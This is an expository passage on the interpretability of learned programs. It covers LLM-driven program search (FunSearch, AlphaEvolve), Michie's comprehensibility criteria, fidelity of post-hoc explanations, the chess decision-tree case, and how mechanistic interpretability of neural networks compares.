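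A language model can also replace the random mutation and crossover of genetic programming. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that does this. The user writes a function that scores solutions and a program with one part missing, and FunSearch evolves the missing part. It repeatedly picks two earlier versions, favouring high scores and short code, and labels the worse one v0 and the better one v1. The language model then writes v2. FunSearch runs and scores v2, and stores it if it works.

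FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. Every four hours it discards the worse half of the populations and restarts each discarded one from the best program of a surviving population. The experiments used about a million samples from a fairly small language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the model's training on code written by people biases it towards similar code, a bias that random mutation lacks.

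One problem given to FunSearch was to find large *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. For n = 2 there are nine lists, and the largest cap set has four. For n = 8 nobody knows the maximum. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each list a priority, and a fixed program added lists in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The best function produced a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs found one of that size.

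A computer can check that a cap set is valid by examining every set of three lists, so nobody has to trust the language model or understand the function. But reading the code helped the researchers with a related problem, which gives a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n. FunSearch first improved the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the evolved function treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three, which revealed a symmetry in the solution. They restricted the search to solutions with symmetries of this kind, which let them search in higher dimensions and raise the bound to 2.2202.

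This is a good example of people learning from a machine's program and using what they learned. However, the readers were specialists, and the comparison was with a bare list of numbers rather than a neural network.

FunSearch's other main problem, online bin packing, requires a program to generalise from data. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a container without knowing what comes next. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest container that still has room. FunSearch's programs use such a container only if the item fills it almost completely, and otherwise usually choose one that will have more space left. On a test with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more containers than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. A person can state this strategy in a sentence, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues added the comments in the published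 code by hand.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to FunSearch. It can change whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines. It also uses stronger language models, so it needs only thousands of samples. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the best comparable method, which needed 49. In 2026, Laurynas Tamulevičius of Google announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available to Google Cloud customers.

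AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for Google's data centres, which must assign each computing job to a machine. If a job uses up a machine's processors but little of its memory, the remaining memory goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule scores each machine as

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the highest score is best. A machine with c = 0.5 and m = 0.5 scores −3. One with c = 0.9 and m = 0.1 scores about −10.1, because the two ratios penalise a lopsided fit. Anyone can work out from the formula how it will rank two machines.

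According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google did not publish a measurement of how much easier the rule was to work with.

Most uses of these systems are optimisation, with a score to maximise and no examples to fit, but they can also support induction. A speaker at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences described cases in which AlphaEvolve turned results for a finite number of inputs into a formula valid for all inputs. In some of these cases, other AI systems then helped prove the formula, which removes the uncertainty left by a finite set of examples.

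### What changes during the search

A rising score does not show whether the programs contain new ideas. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants. Edits that changed the structure of an algorithm, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

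On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. This growth is modest compared with the bloat of classical genetic programming, but constants are hard to interpret because the code rarely includes a reason for a value such as 0.37. Many of the late improvements may also have been unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their constants with a standard optimiser, using 24 test runs each. In 13 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program of the whole evolutionary run.

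Other evidence also suggests that evolutionary search may contribute less than it appears to. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that much simpler methods can perform about as well. However, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when every prompt started from the same initial program, though they tested this on only two problems.

The programming tasks had hidden test cases, which revealed overfitting. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the tasks that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored. On one task, a system's visible score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points; another system gained 1,606 points. Scoring programs by running them rules out those that fail the visible tests, but the user needs separate tests to find out whether the remaining programs work on other cases.

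Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 cases in which a run had found a new best program, and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original score, but were almost never the same program. An engineer can learn how the winning program works by reading it, but should be cautious about treating its design as necessary, since the same prompt could have produced a different one.

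## What it means to understand a learned program

Someone who uses the grandparent clauses to work out that Jake is Ted's grandparent understands something about the program. So does an Excel user who can predict what FlashFill will put in the next cell without seeing any code. Researchers have defined understanding in several ways to cover such differences. The definitions mostly agree about small programs with familiar names but disagree about many other programs.

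### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie's 1988 proposal contains three standards for a learning system, each stricter than the one before. As Muggleton and colleagues state them, they are

- *weak*: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data;
- *strong*: the system also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form;
- *ultra-strong*: the system also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than a person who has studied only the training data.

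*Learning to Play* (2026) classes most modern machine learning as weak, including AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. Metagol meets the strong criterion when it returns the grandparent program. But a system that returns a 200-symbol formula also meets it, because only the ultra-strong criterion depends on whether a person can follow the result.

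Other authors have reworded the criteria in ways that change which systems meet them. *Learning to Play* requires strong AI to provide hypotheses and explanations but doesn't mention symbols, so a neural network that came with a good explanation in English might qualify. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes the ultra-strong criterion as an improvement in "joint performance". If this means the performance of the person and the machine together, a person could meet it by copying the machine's answers. If the machine is right 95% of the time and a self-taught person 70%, copying would raise the joint score by 25 points and teach the person nothing. Muggleton and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the person alone.

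### A comprehension test for programs

Michie's criteria were hard to apply because nobody had a way to measure whether a person had understood a program. Muggleton and colleagues based their measure on school reading tests, in which a child answers questions about a passage, including some whose answers the passage only implies. Their equivalent for programs uses the three-clause grandparent program with p1, but calls the main relation p. It adds two facts, that John is Mary's father and that Mary is Harry's mother, and the reader has to say whether p(john,harry) is true, which it is because p means "grandparent".

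For a program P, a predicate p and a group of people S, they define

- *comprehensibility*, C(S,P): the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again;
- *inspection time*, T(S,P): the average time they spend studying P before they apply it;
- *predicate recognition*, R(S,p): how often they give the right everyday name to a predicate that has a meaningless label, such as p1;
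- *textual complexity*, Sz(P): the number of times predicate symbols, function symbols and variables occur in P.

Of these measures, only textual complexity does not require human participants. The clause `grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` has three predicate symbols and six variable occurrences, so its textual complexity is nine. The four-clause grandparent program therefore has a textual complexity of 36, and the three-clause version with `p1` has 21. Muggleton and colleagues expected comprehensibility to fall as textual complexity and inspection time rose, and to rise with predicate recognition. The definitions do not depend on these predictions, which are for experiments to test.

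A predicate is *public* for a group if every member already has the concept, and *private* otherwise. The same predicate can be public for chess players and private for everyone else, so a program's comprehensibility depends on who reads it. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites these definitions to rebut the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. The rebuttal is fair, but three of the four definitions describe measurements on people, and their values can change with the group.

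Under the definition of comprehensibility, people who have understood nothing can still score well, because the new cases are a random sample. The family tree of 17 people has 272 ordered pairs of different people, of which 16 are grandparent and grandchild, so someone who always answered "no" would be right about 94% of the time. A useful test needs a better balance of questions or a comparison with guessing.

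The rule against looking at the program again makes the test partly one of memory. Muggleton and colleagues did not follow this rule strictly in their own experiment on family relations, and showed the program again alongside the first question. A person may do well with the program in view and badly without it, so the two versions of the test measure different abilities.

People can understand a program perfectly and still give wrong answers if the program is wrong. The father-then-father clause finds only six of the 16 grandparent pairs. On a test with those 16 pairs and 16 non-grandparent pairs, someone who applied the clause without a mistake would be right about grandparents only 69% of the time. To test the ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton and colleagues therefore score answers against the target concept. They compare people who have studied a set of examples E with people who have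 studied M(E), the program that a learning algorithm M produced from E.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this comparison into a number, the *explanatory effect*:

E_ex = C_ex − C

Here C_ex is a group's average accuracy on new cases after brief study of an explanation based on the learned program, and C is the average accuracy after studying the examples alone. If self-study leads to 60% accuracy and the explanation to 75%, the effect is +15 percentage points, and the explanation is *beneficial*. If accuracy falls to 50%, the effect is −10 points and the explanation is *harmful*. Earlier definitions had no term for an explanation that leaves people worse off than no explanation at all. (Ai and colleagues found cases of both kinds, which a later section describes.)

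The explanatory effect does not measure how well people understand a program. If people can easily work out the concept from the examples, even a perfectly clear program will have an effect near zero. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised noughts and crosses, which many participants could already play perfectly. The effect also depends on how the program is presented. Their participants saw text and pictures generated from the learned rules, so a good or bad result might be due to the presentation rather than the rules themselves.

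### Reading, simulating, predicting, verifying and learning

Outside ILP, the most common vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton distinguishes *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanations*, which provide other information about it. Transparency has three levels. *Simulatability* applies to the whole model, *decomposability* to its parts, such as individual parameters, and *algorithmic transparency* to the training algorithm.

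*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. The study limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. What counts as reasonable depends on the user, according to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which adds, following Lipton, that this ambiguity disappears once a model is a few orders of magnitude larger.

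Some of the systems in earlier sections differ in algorithmic transparency. Popper has a lot, since its inventors could prove that it returns a smallest solution. ALBI has much less, because a language model proposes its programs. Both may return the same clause, and a reader can simulate it equally well whichever system produced it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same term for the procedure a trained model follows to generate its output, so papers that use the term do not always mean the same property.

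Much of the disagreement about whether programs are understandable comes from using one word for five abilities:

| Ability | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Read | Say what each part of the model states |
| Simulate | Work out the model's output for a given input, with the model in view |
| Predict | Anticipate the output by any means |
| Verify | Establish that the model does what it should on every input that matters |
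| Learn | Do the task better afterwards, without the model |

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. FlashFill's users learn to predict its output by watching cells fill up, and most never read a program. Verifying a program requires a standard to compare it with. A reader who didn't already know what Andersen's analysis was supposed to do could simulate GPT 5.4 Pro's faulty rule for it step by step without noticing anything wrong.

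Some older definitions combine several of these abilities. The thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) defines a representation as "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and can check it by applying it mentally to any case. Shapiro thought that some computer programs of the time failed the first condition and almost all failed the second. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) instead defined an interaction as intelligible to a user if the machine's concept descriptions stay logically equivalent to concepts the user has. The predicate p1 can meet this definition despite its label, since it is equivalent to "parent", but a correct rule for a concept that nobody has yet would fail until someone learned it.

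### The model as its own explanation

An *inherently interpretable* model is one that people can understand directly, so the model serves as its own explanation. A *post-hoc explanation* is a separate account of a model, produced after training. Lipton warns that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc methods investigate what individual parameters do, which is a matter of transparency.

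One kind of post-hoc explanation is a substitute model. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its answers. A decision tree is a series of tests, where each result leads to another test or to a final answer. TREPAN uses the network's answers instead of the correct ones because the tree is meant to match the network.

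*Fidelity* is how closely a substitute or an explanation matches the model it stands for. For a model f and a substitute g that both assign classes, the simplest measure is the share of n test inputs on which they agree:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ_i [g(x_i) = f(x_i)]

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Accuracy compares a model with the correct answers, so a substitute can be more accurate than the original and still describe it badly. Suppose there are two classes, a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly, and a tree agrees with the network on 90 cases. The tree is right on all 100 if it differs from the network exactly where the network is wrong, but on only 80 if all ten differences fall on cases the network got right.

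An explanation can have high fidelity on a set of inputs and still be false. Someone who looked only at Ben Zorn's spreadsheet of page visits might say that FlashFill's program counts visits to pages in the "pictures" directory. This explanation agrees with the program on every row, so its fidelity on that data is 100%, but the program tests for six slashes.

A program that serves as its own explanation has perfect fidelity, because the explanation and the program are the same thing. This advantage covers only the code that runs. Researchers added the meaningful names to Igor's programs and the comments to FunSearch's, and a mistaken name, comment or English summary would mislead a reader just as a bad post-hoc explanation would. Perfect fidelity also does not make a program easier to follow.

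A neural network does not meet Michie's strong criterion even if TREPAN's tree agrees with it on 95% of inputs, because the network's own hypothesis is still not in symbolic form. A user who discards the network and uses the tree instead does have a symbolic model, though its accuracy may differ from the network's.

### The chess tree that nobody could follow

A well-known warning against equating "symbolic" with "understandable" comes from a chess endgame. In 1978 Michie gave a graduate class at Stanford a hard programming exercise about king and rook against king and knight. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor, solved it by developing ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. He then took on a harder version, in which the program must decide whether the side with the rook has a move that lets it capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn, whatever the opponent does.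 Michie (1985) reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that chess masters took up to half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong.

Quinlan worked out 49 attributes of a chess position that seemed relevant. ID3 then took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree with 177 nodes from 715 examples. The tree was accurate and ran five times as fast as the best search program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. But when a chess master looked at the tree, the result was "just a total blackout". Michie's group had the same problem with other chess material, as did industrial colleagues with fault-finding for circuit boards.

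The tree meets Michie's strong criterion, and the master could have followed it for any one position by answering one test after another. But the master could not find a strategy in it, a reason why these tests in this order should give the right answer. Quinlan drew a similar conclusion about trees in general in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, and questioned whether structures so opaque to experts count as knowledge.

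Michie's case shows that experts can fail to recognise their own subject in a correct symbolic model. He reports the master's reaction but no test score, so the case does not show how accurately anyone could have used the tree after studying it.

Shapiro looked for a remedy using a different endgame, in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion and Black has a king and a rook. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and the program has to identify the ones White can win. With a chess expert's help, Shapiro divided the problem into nine parts that correspond to ideas a player would recognise, such as a double attack on the king and another square. A version of ID3 learned a small tree for each part, one of which has only 11 nodes.

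Shapiro also had ID3 learn single trees for the whole problem. These averaged about 96 nodes, were also correct on every position, and took about 15% less computation to run. Shapiro rates the structured version "excellent" for brain-compatibility and the single trees "poor", though these are ratings and not measurements. Since both versions give the same answer for every position, any difference in how well people understand them must come from how they are written.

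The division into parts also contained information that ID3 had not extracted from the examples. With that division, 61 examples were enough to learn a perfect solution, while trees learned from the same examples without it were right on only about 72% of positions. A person supplied the division, so this result supports the use of well-chosen background knowledge more than it supports induction by itself. A learner that invents predicates has to find such divisions without help, and they may not match a player's ideas.

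Data can also be opaque. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, describe the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight, for which a computer had already calculated the result of every position. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending, but a test then showed that he had only partly mastered it. Michie designed the ultra-strong criterion for this situation, where the machine has all the answers but may not be able to teach them.

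### Where the definitions disagree

The chess tree is one of several cases on which the definitions give different verdicts:

| Model | Symbolic? | Can a person work out one answer? | Can a person grasp the whole? | Do the parts make sense separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent program with meaningless names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only once the reader decodes them |
| System of 30,000 rules | Yes | Yes, given a list of the rules used | No | Yes |
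| Recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi | Yes | Only for a few discs | Yes, with some training | Partly |
| Chess tree with 177 nodes | Yes | Yes | No | The tests do, the branches do not |
| Weighted sum of three inputs | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Suppose we replace the names in a program about families with meaningless ones, so that father and mother become q1 and q2 and the people become pairs of letters. Anyone who could run the program by hand still can, and comprehensibility may be high. But predicate recognition may be low, because nothing in the text points to families. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and that decomposability requires every input to be readily interpretable. This program is a counterexample if simulation means only calculating the output.

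Predicate recognition can also be too strict. Some of Muggleton and colleagues' participants described the disguised grandparent relation as two things connected by an "internode". They had read the rule correctly without recognising a family relation. A concept that is new to everyone may be the most valuable thing a learner can find, but it has no everyday name, so recognition cannot be measured.

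During the 1980s, engineers used a rule-learning product called RuleMaster to build BMT, an expert system with 30,000 rules. Muggleton and Michie report that it took nine person-years and that Siemens was still using it full-time in 1996. Reading the rules at one a minute would take 500 hours, not counting the time needed to work out how they interact. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* states that a person can't calculate a model's decision by thought alone when the model has a very large number of rules, even simple ones. No one could pass a comprehension test on such a program after brief study. But the system can display the rules behind a single decision for a specialist to check, so whether the program counts as understandable depends on whether the question is about one decision or all of them.

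Igor2's recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi has two rules, but simulating it for ten discs takes 1,023 moves. A reader who understands recursion can verify the program without simulating it. If it moves nine discs correctly, it also moves ten, because it moves nine out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the nine back on top. The one-disc case is obviously right, so by the same reasoning the program works for any number of discs. A beginner could trace all seven moves for three discs and still not see why they work.

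A program with lower textual complexity can be harder to understand. If a program uses only father and mother, "great-grandparent" needs eight clauses and has a complexity of 96, while "ancestor" needs four and has a complexity of 30. But Muggleton and colleagues found that "ancestor" was the hardest of their four family relations, and fewer than half of the participants could name it.

A model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold can be simulated by anyone with a pencil. It is also the simplest possible neural network, a single unit whose weights gradient descent can set. If a short equation counts as symbolic when symbolic regression finds it, this model should count too. Most neural networks are hard to simulate because they are large and many of their units feed into others, and the training method does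 not by itself make a model opaque.

The weights of a linear model can mislead a reader even when the model is simple. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are always equal in the data. Then 2a + 0b and 5a − 3b give the same total for every case. A reader of the first version would conclude that b has no effect, while a reader of the second would conclude that b counts against a "yes". Either reader could calculate every answer correctly and still be unable to learn from the weights what b does.

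## The argument that induced programs are more interpretable

Written out in full, the argument that Schmid and others make for induced programs has five premises, which need different kinds of support:

| | Premise | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program is the whole model, so reading it cannot mislead anyone about what the model does. | Conceptual analysis |
| 2 | Its parts have meanings that people already know. | Experiments with readers |
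| 3 | The search favours short programs, which are easier to understand. | Proofs about the algorithm for "short", experiments for "easier" |
| 4 | People and software tools can run, check and correct the program piece by piece. | Proofs about what computers can check, experiments on what people can |
| 5 | A trained neural network offers none of this to the same degree. | Comparisons on the same task |

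If all five are true, anyone who has to understand a learned model is better off with an induced program than with a neural network.

### Premise 1: the program is the whole model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends this premise for interpretable models in general. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, and if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that such explanations must be wrong for some inputs, and users cannot tell which. This slightly overstates the case, because a short description of a long model can be exactly right. For example, "T = a × √a" exactly describes the 12-symbol formula for a planet's year, although nobody has an exact short description of a large neural network.

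Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could use race as a stand-in even if COMPAS does not use it. Outsiders cannot check, because COMPAS is proprietary. Rudin contrasts it with a learned list of three rules that is about as accurate, and anyone who reads the list can see that it uses only age and the number of past crimes, not race.

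The premise is true of the grandparent program, but it becomes doubtful when the background knowledge contains something that nobody can read. Suppose a learner returns this rule for the camera images of a self-driving car:

```
brake(X) :- in_view(X,Y), pedestrian(Y), close(Y).
```

The rule looks as clear as the grandparent clauses. But if `pedestrian` is a neural network that works on raw pixels, the reader knows what the car does once it has detected a pedestrian, but not what the network classifies as one. In the extreme case, a learner could return `cat(X) :- network(X)`, which is short and symbolic but no more informative than the network.

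The learner cannot easily avoid this by defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. *Summary – TerpreT* (2016), which presents a language for learning programs, points out that programming languages are not designed for writing image classifiers, so there is no reason to expect source code to suit the task. People can have similar trouble with attributes that others have named. In Schmid's example, a mushroom guide depends on whether the cap is bell-shaped or conical, but a beginner may be unable to tell the difference.

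An advocate can reply that the program confines the opaque part. If the car fails to brake, an engineer can check which of the three conditions came out false for that image, and can test the pedestrian detector separately. That is an advantage over a single network that goes from pixels to brakes, but it does not help anyone predict which images will fool the detector. If each condition is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time, and the rule does not show when. The premise therefore needs to be qualified. Reading a program accurately shows how it combines its background predicates, but it shows what the whole model does only if those predicates are readable too.

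### Premise 2: the parts have familiar meanings

This is true of "father" and "mother", but not of invented names such as p1, Igor's G2 or most functions in a DreamCoder library. However, an invented predicate always comes with a definition. A reader can replace p1 with "father or mother" and continue in this way until only the original vocabulary is left, whereas a unit in a neural network has no definition in words. The reader's patience limits how far this can go. If each invented predicate uses two others from the level below, a predicate ten levels up unfolds into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 uses of the original vocabulary. Long before that point, the reader has to recognise some of the intermediate concepts and name them. The trials in the next section measured whether people can do this.

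Familiar words don't guarantee that a model is interpretable either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates three aspects of interpretability. A model is *syntactically* interpretable if the user can grasp and apply it, *epistemically* interpretable if it agrees with what the user already knows, and *pragmatically* interpretable if it serves the user's purpose. Its example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model uses familiar words and is easy to apply, but it doesn't agree with what people know about the weather. The example also shows a benefit of readable models, since a reader can reject this one at a glance.

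A familiar term can also have an unexpected effect in a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes how a linear model may associate vaccination with either higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. Old people are more likely to be vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu. A rule learner with no access to age could return "vaccinated people are at higher risk" for the same reason. A reader who knows what "vaccinated" means could still wrongly conclude that vaccines increase the risk.

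### Premise 3: short programs

This premise makes one claim about algorithms and another about people. The claim about algorithms is well supported, since Cropper and Morel proved that Popper returns a smallest solution in its search space. But if the task is complicated, even the smallest program that fits may be very large. For this reason, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* denies that rule-based systems, decision trees or linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

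A single decision can be easy to follow even in a long program, such as the expert system BMT with its 30,000 rules. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) illustrates its methods on trees with 500 leaves that classify black-and-white images of handwritten digits. A tree of this size contains 499 yes-or-no tests, but if it is evenly balanced, no image goes through more than nine of them. However, each test concerns a single pixel, which means little by itself, so even a list of nine tests would do little to explain why the tree classified an image as a 3.

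The claim that people find smaller models more comprehensible has less support than its popularity suggests. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's observation from 2000 that no study had shown this. They showed learned rules from four domains to 390 people recruited online and collected nearly 3,000 judgments of how plausible the rules were. People did not prefer the shorter rules, and in two domains they weakly preferred longer ones.

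Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to known errors in human judgment, including the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. An extra condition can make a rule more convincing by making it sound more specific. But their study measured which rules people would accept as an explanation, not how accurately people could apply them, so short rules may still be easier to use. This matters for designers who want users to trust a system, because the most convincing rule may not be the one users understand best.

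### Premise 4: running, checking and correcting

*Summary – TerpreT* gives the basic case for this premise, which is that a person can inspect, debug and modify source code. Suppose a learner has seen no family in which a grandmother's son has children, so its grandparent program lacks the mother-then-father clause. A reader who notices the gap can type in the missing line. The program contains no negation, so an added clause can only add conclusions, and every grandparent pair that the program already recognised stays recognised. The owner of a neural network would normally collect more examples and retrain it, which could change its answers elsewhere. (An answer set program with defaults and exceptions loses part of this advantage, because a new rule can overturn old conclusions.)

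People are also less likely to make mistakes when using small models. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors for each person. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error, compared with 2% for a model that needs only two entries. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that judges are supposed to account for it themselves but many may not know it is left out. With a readable model, they could see that the factor was missing.

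Some checks are hard even when the model is easy to read. One is explaining a particular answer by finding a *sufficient reason*, a set of inputs that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are. In the family tree of 17 people, the learner has 21 facts. Two of them, that Jake is Alice's father and that Alice is Ted's mother, are a sufficient reason for concluding that Jake is Ted's grandparent. The program makes this reason easy to find. In general, though, finding the smallest sufficient reason may require searching very many sets of inputs, and 21 facts already have about two million subsets.

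Theorists use such questions to compare kinds of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) notes that no known method for finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast in every case, even for a single decision tree. Other questions are easy for a single tree but become harder when many trees vote on the answer, so a model made entirely of readable parts can be hard to explain as a whole. Most of the questions in the study remain manageable if the number of trees is small, but limiting the number of models does not make ensembles of linear models tractable in the same way.

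Programs still compare well with networks on this measure. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves, under standard assumptions, that a set of explanation questions is strictly easier to answer for a class of tree-like models than for multilayer neural networks. The paper does not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, and its result does not apply to everything inductive programming produces. Prolog allows recursion over lists, and no algorithm can decide for every Prolog program whether it will stop, or for every pair of programs whether they always give the same answers. The expressive power that lets ILP learn short recursive programs therefore rules out some automatic checks that are possible for decision trees. People can still prove properties of particular programs, as with the Tower of Hanoi, but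 someone has to find each proof.

### Premise 5: the comparison with neural networks

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), which presents ∂ILP, claims that even a complex machine-written logic program will be easier to understand than a large array of decimal numbers. Few would disagree if readers had only the raw numbers. The strongest challenge to this premise comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, where researchers have developed tools for finding concepts and algorithms in those numbers.

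They start from the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is *superposition*: the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. Let h be the list of numbers at some point inside the original network. The autoencoder looks for a set of directions D, one for each *feature*, and a list of feature strengths z that minimise

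‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how badly the features reconstruct h, and ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms, as it did between error and length in symbolic regression. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "Texas".

**Tracing an answer.** Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for part of the original network, and traced how the features influence one another. When they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".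 Written as a clause, this would be

```
answer(City,Capital) :- in_state(City,State), capital(State,Capital).
```

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a highlighted word or image region, because it shows that the intermediate step affects the answer.

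The clause is still an incomplete description of the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that a direct association between Dallas and Austin was active alongside the two-step route. In a logic program, this shortcut would be written as another clause, but in a network researchers have to discover it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those cover a small fraction of what the model does. They add uninterpretable "error nodes" to account for the difference between the replacement model and the original. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.

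These difficulties remained in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data with different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Frequent and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Feature names can also mislead. A feature that seems to detect words starting with "s" may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead.

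*Circuits*, the networks of interacting parts that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, typically account for 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that several descriptions may fit one behaviour equally well, and that a replacement model can produce the right output in a different way from the original. So a researcher who finds no circuit for deception in the replacement cannot conclude that the original has none.

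Two runs of a sparse autoencoder on the same network return different accounts of that network, and both may be wrong. Inductive programming has a similar ambiguity, because many programs can fit the same examples and two runs of a program learner may return different ones. But each of those programs is itself the learned model, so its code is an exact account of what the model computes.

Another reply to the premise is to train networks that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on that task. The remaining circuits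 were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well overall.

In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention component uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues checked that each circuit was sufficient for its task by disabling the rest of the model, and that it was necessary by disabling only the circuit.

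A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this algorithm would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 50 symbols only 0.04, which may fall below the threshold. The model did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had found an algorithm in a network, identified its bug and used the bug to predict new behaviour, which premise 4 presents as an advantage of programs.

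Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied in detail took about a day of a researcher's work, even though the team had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

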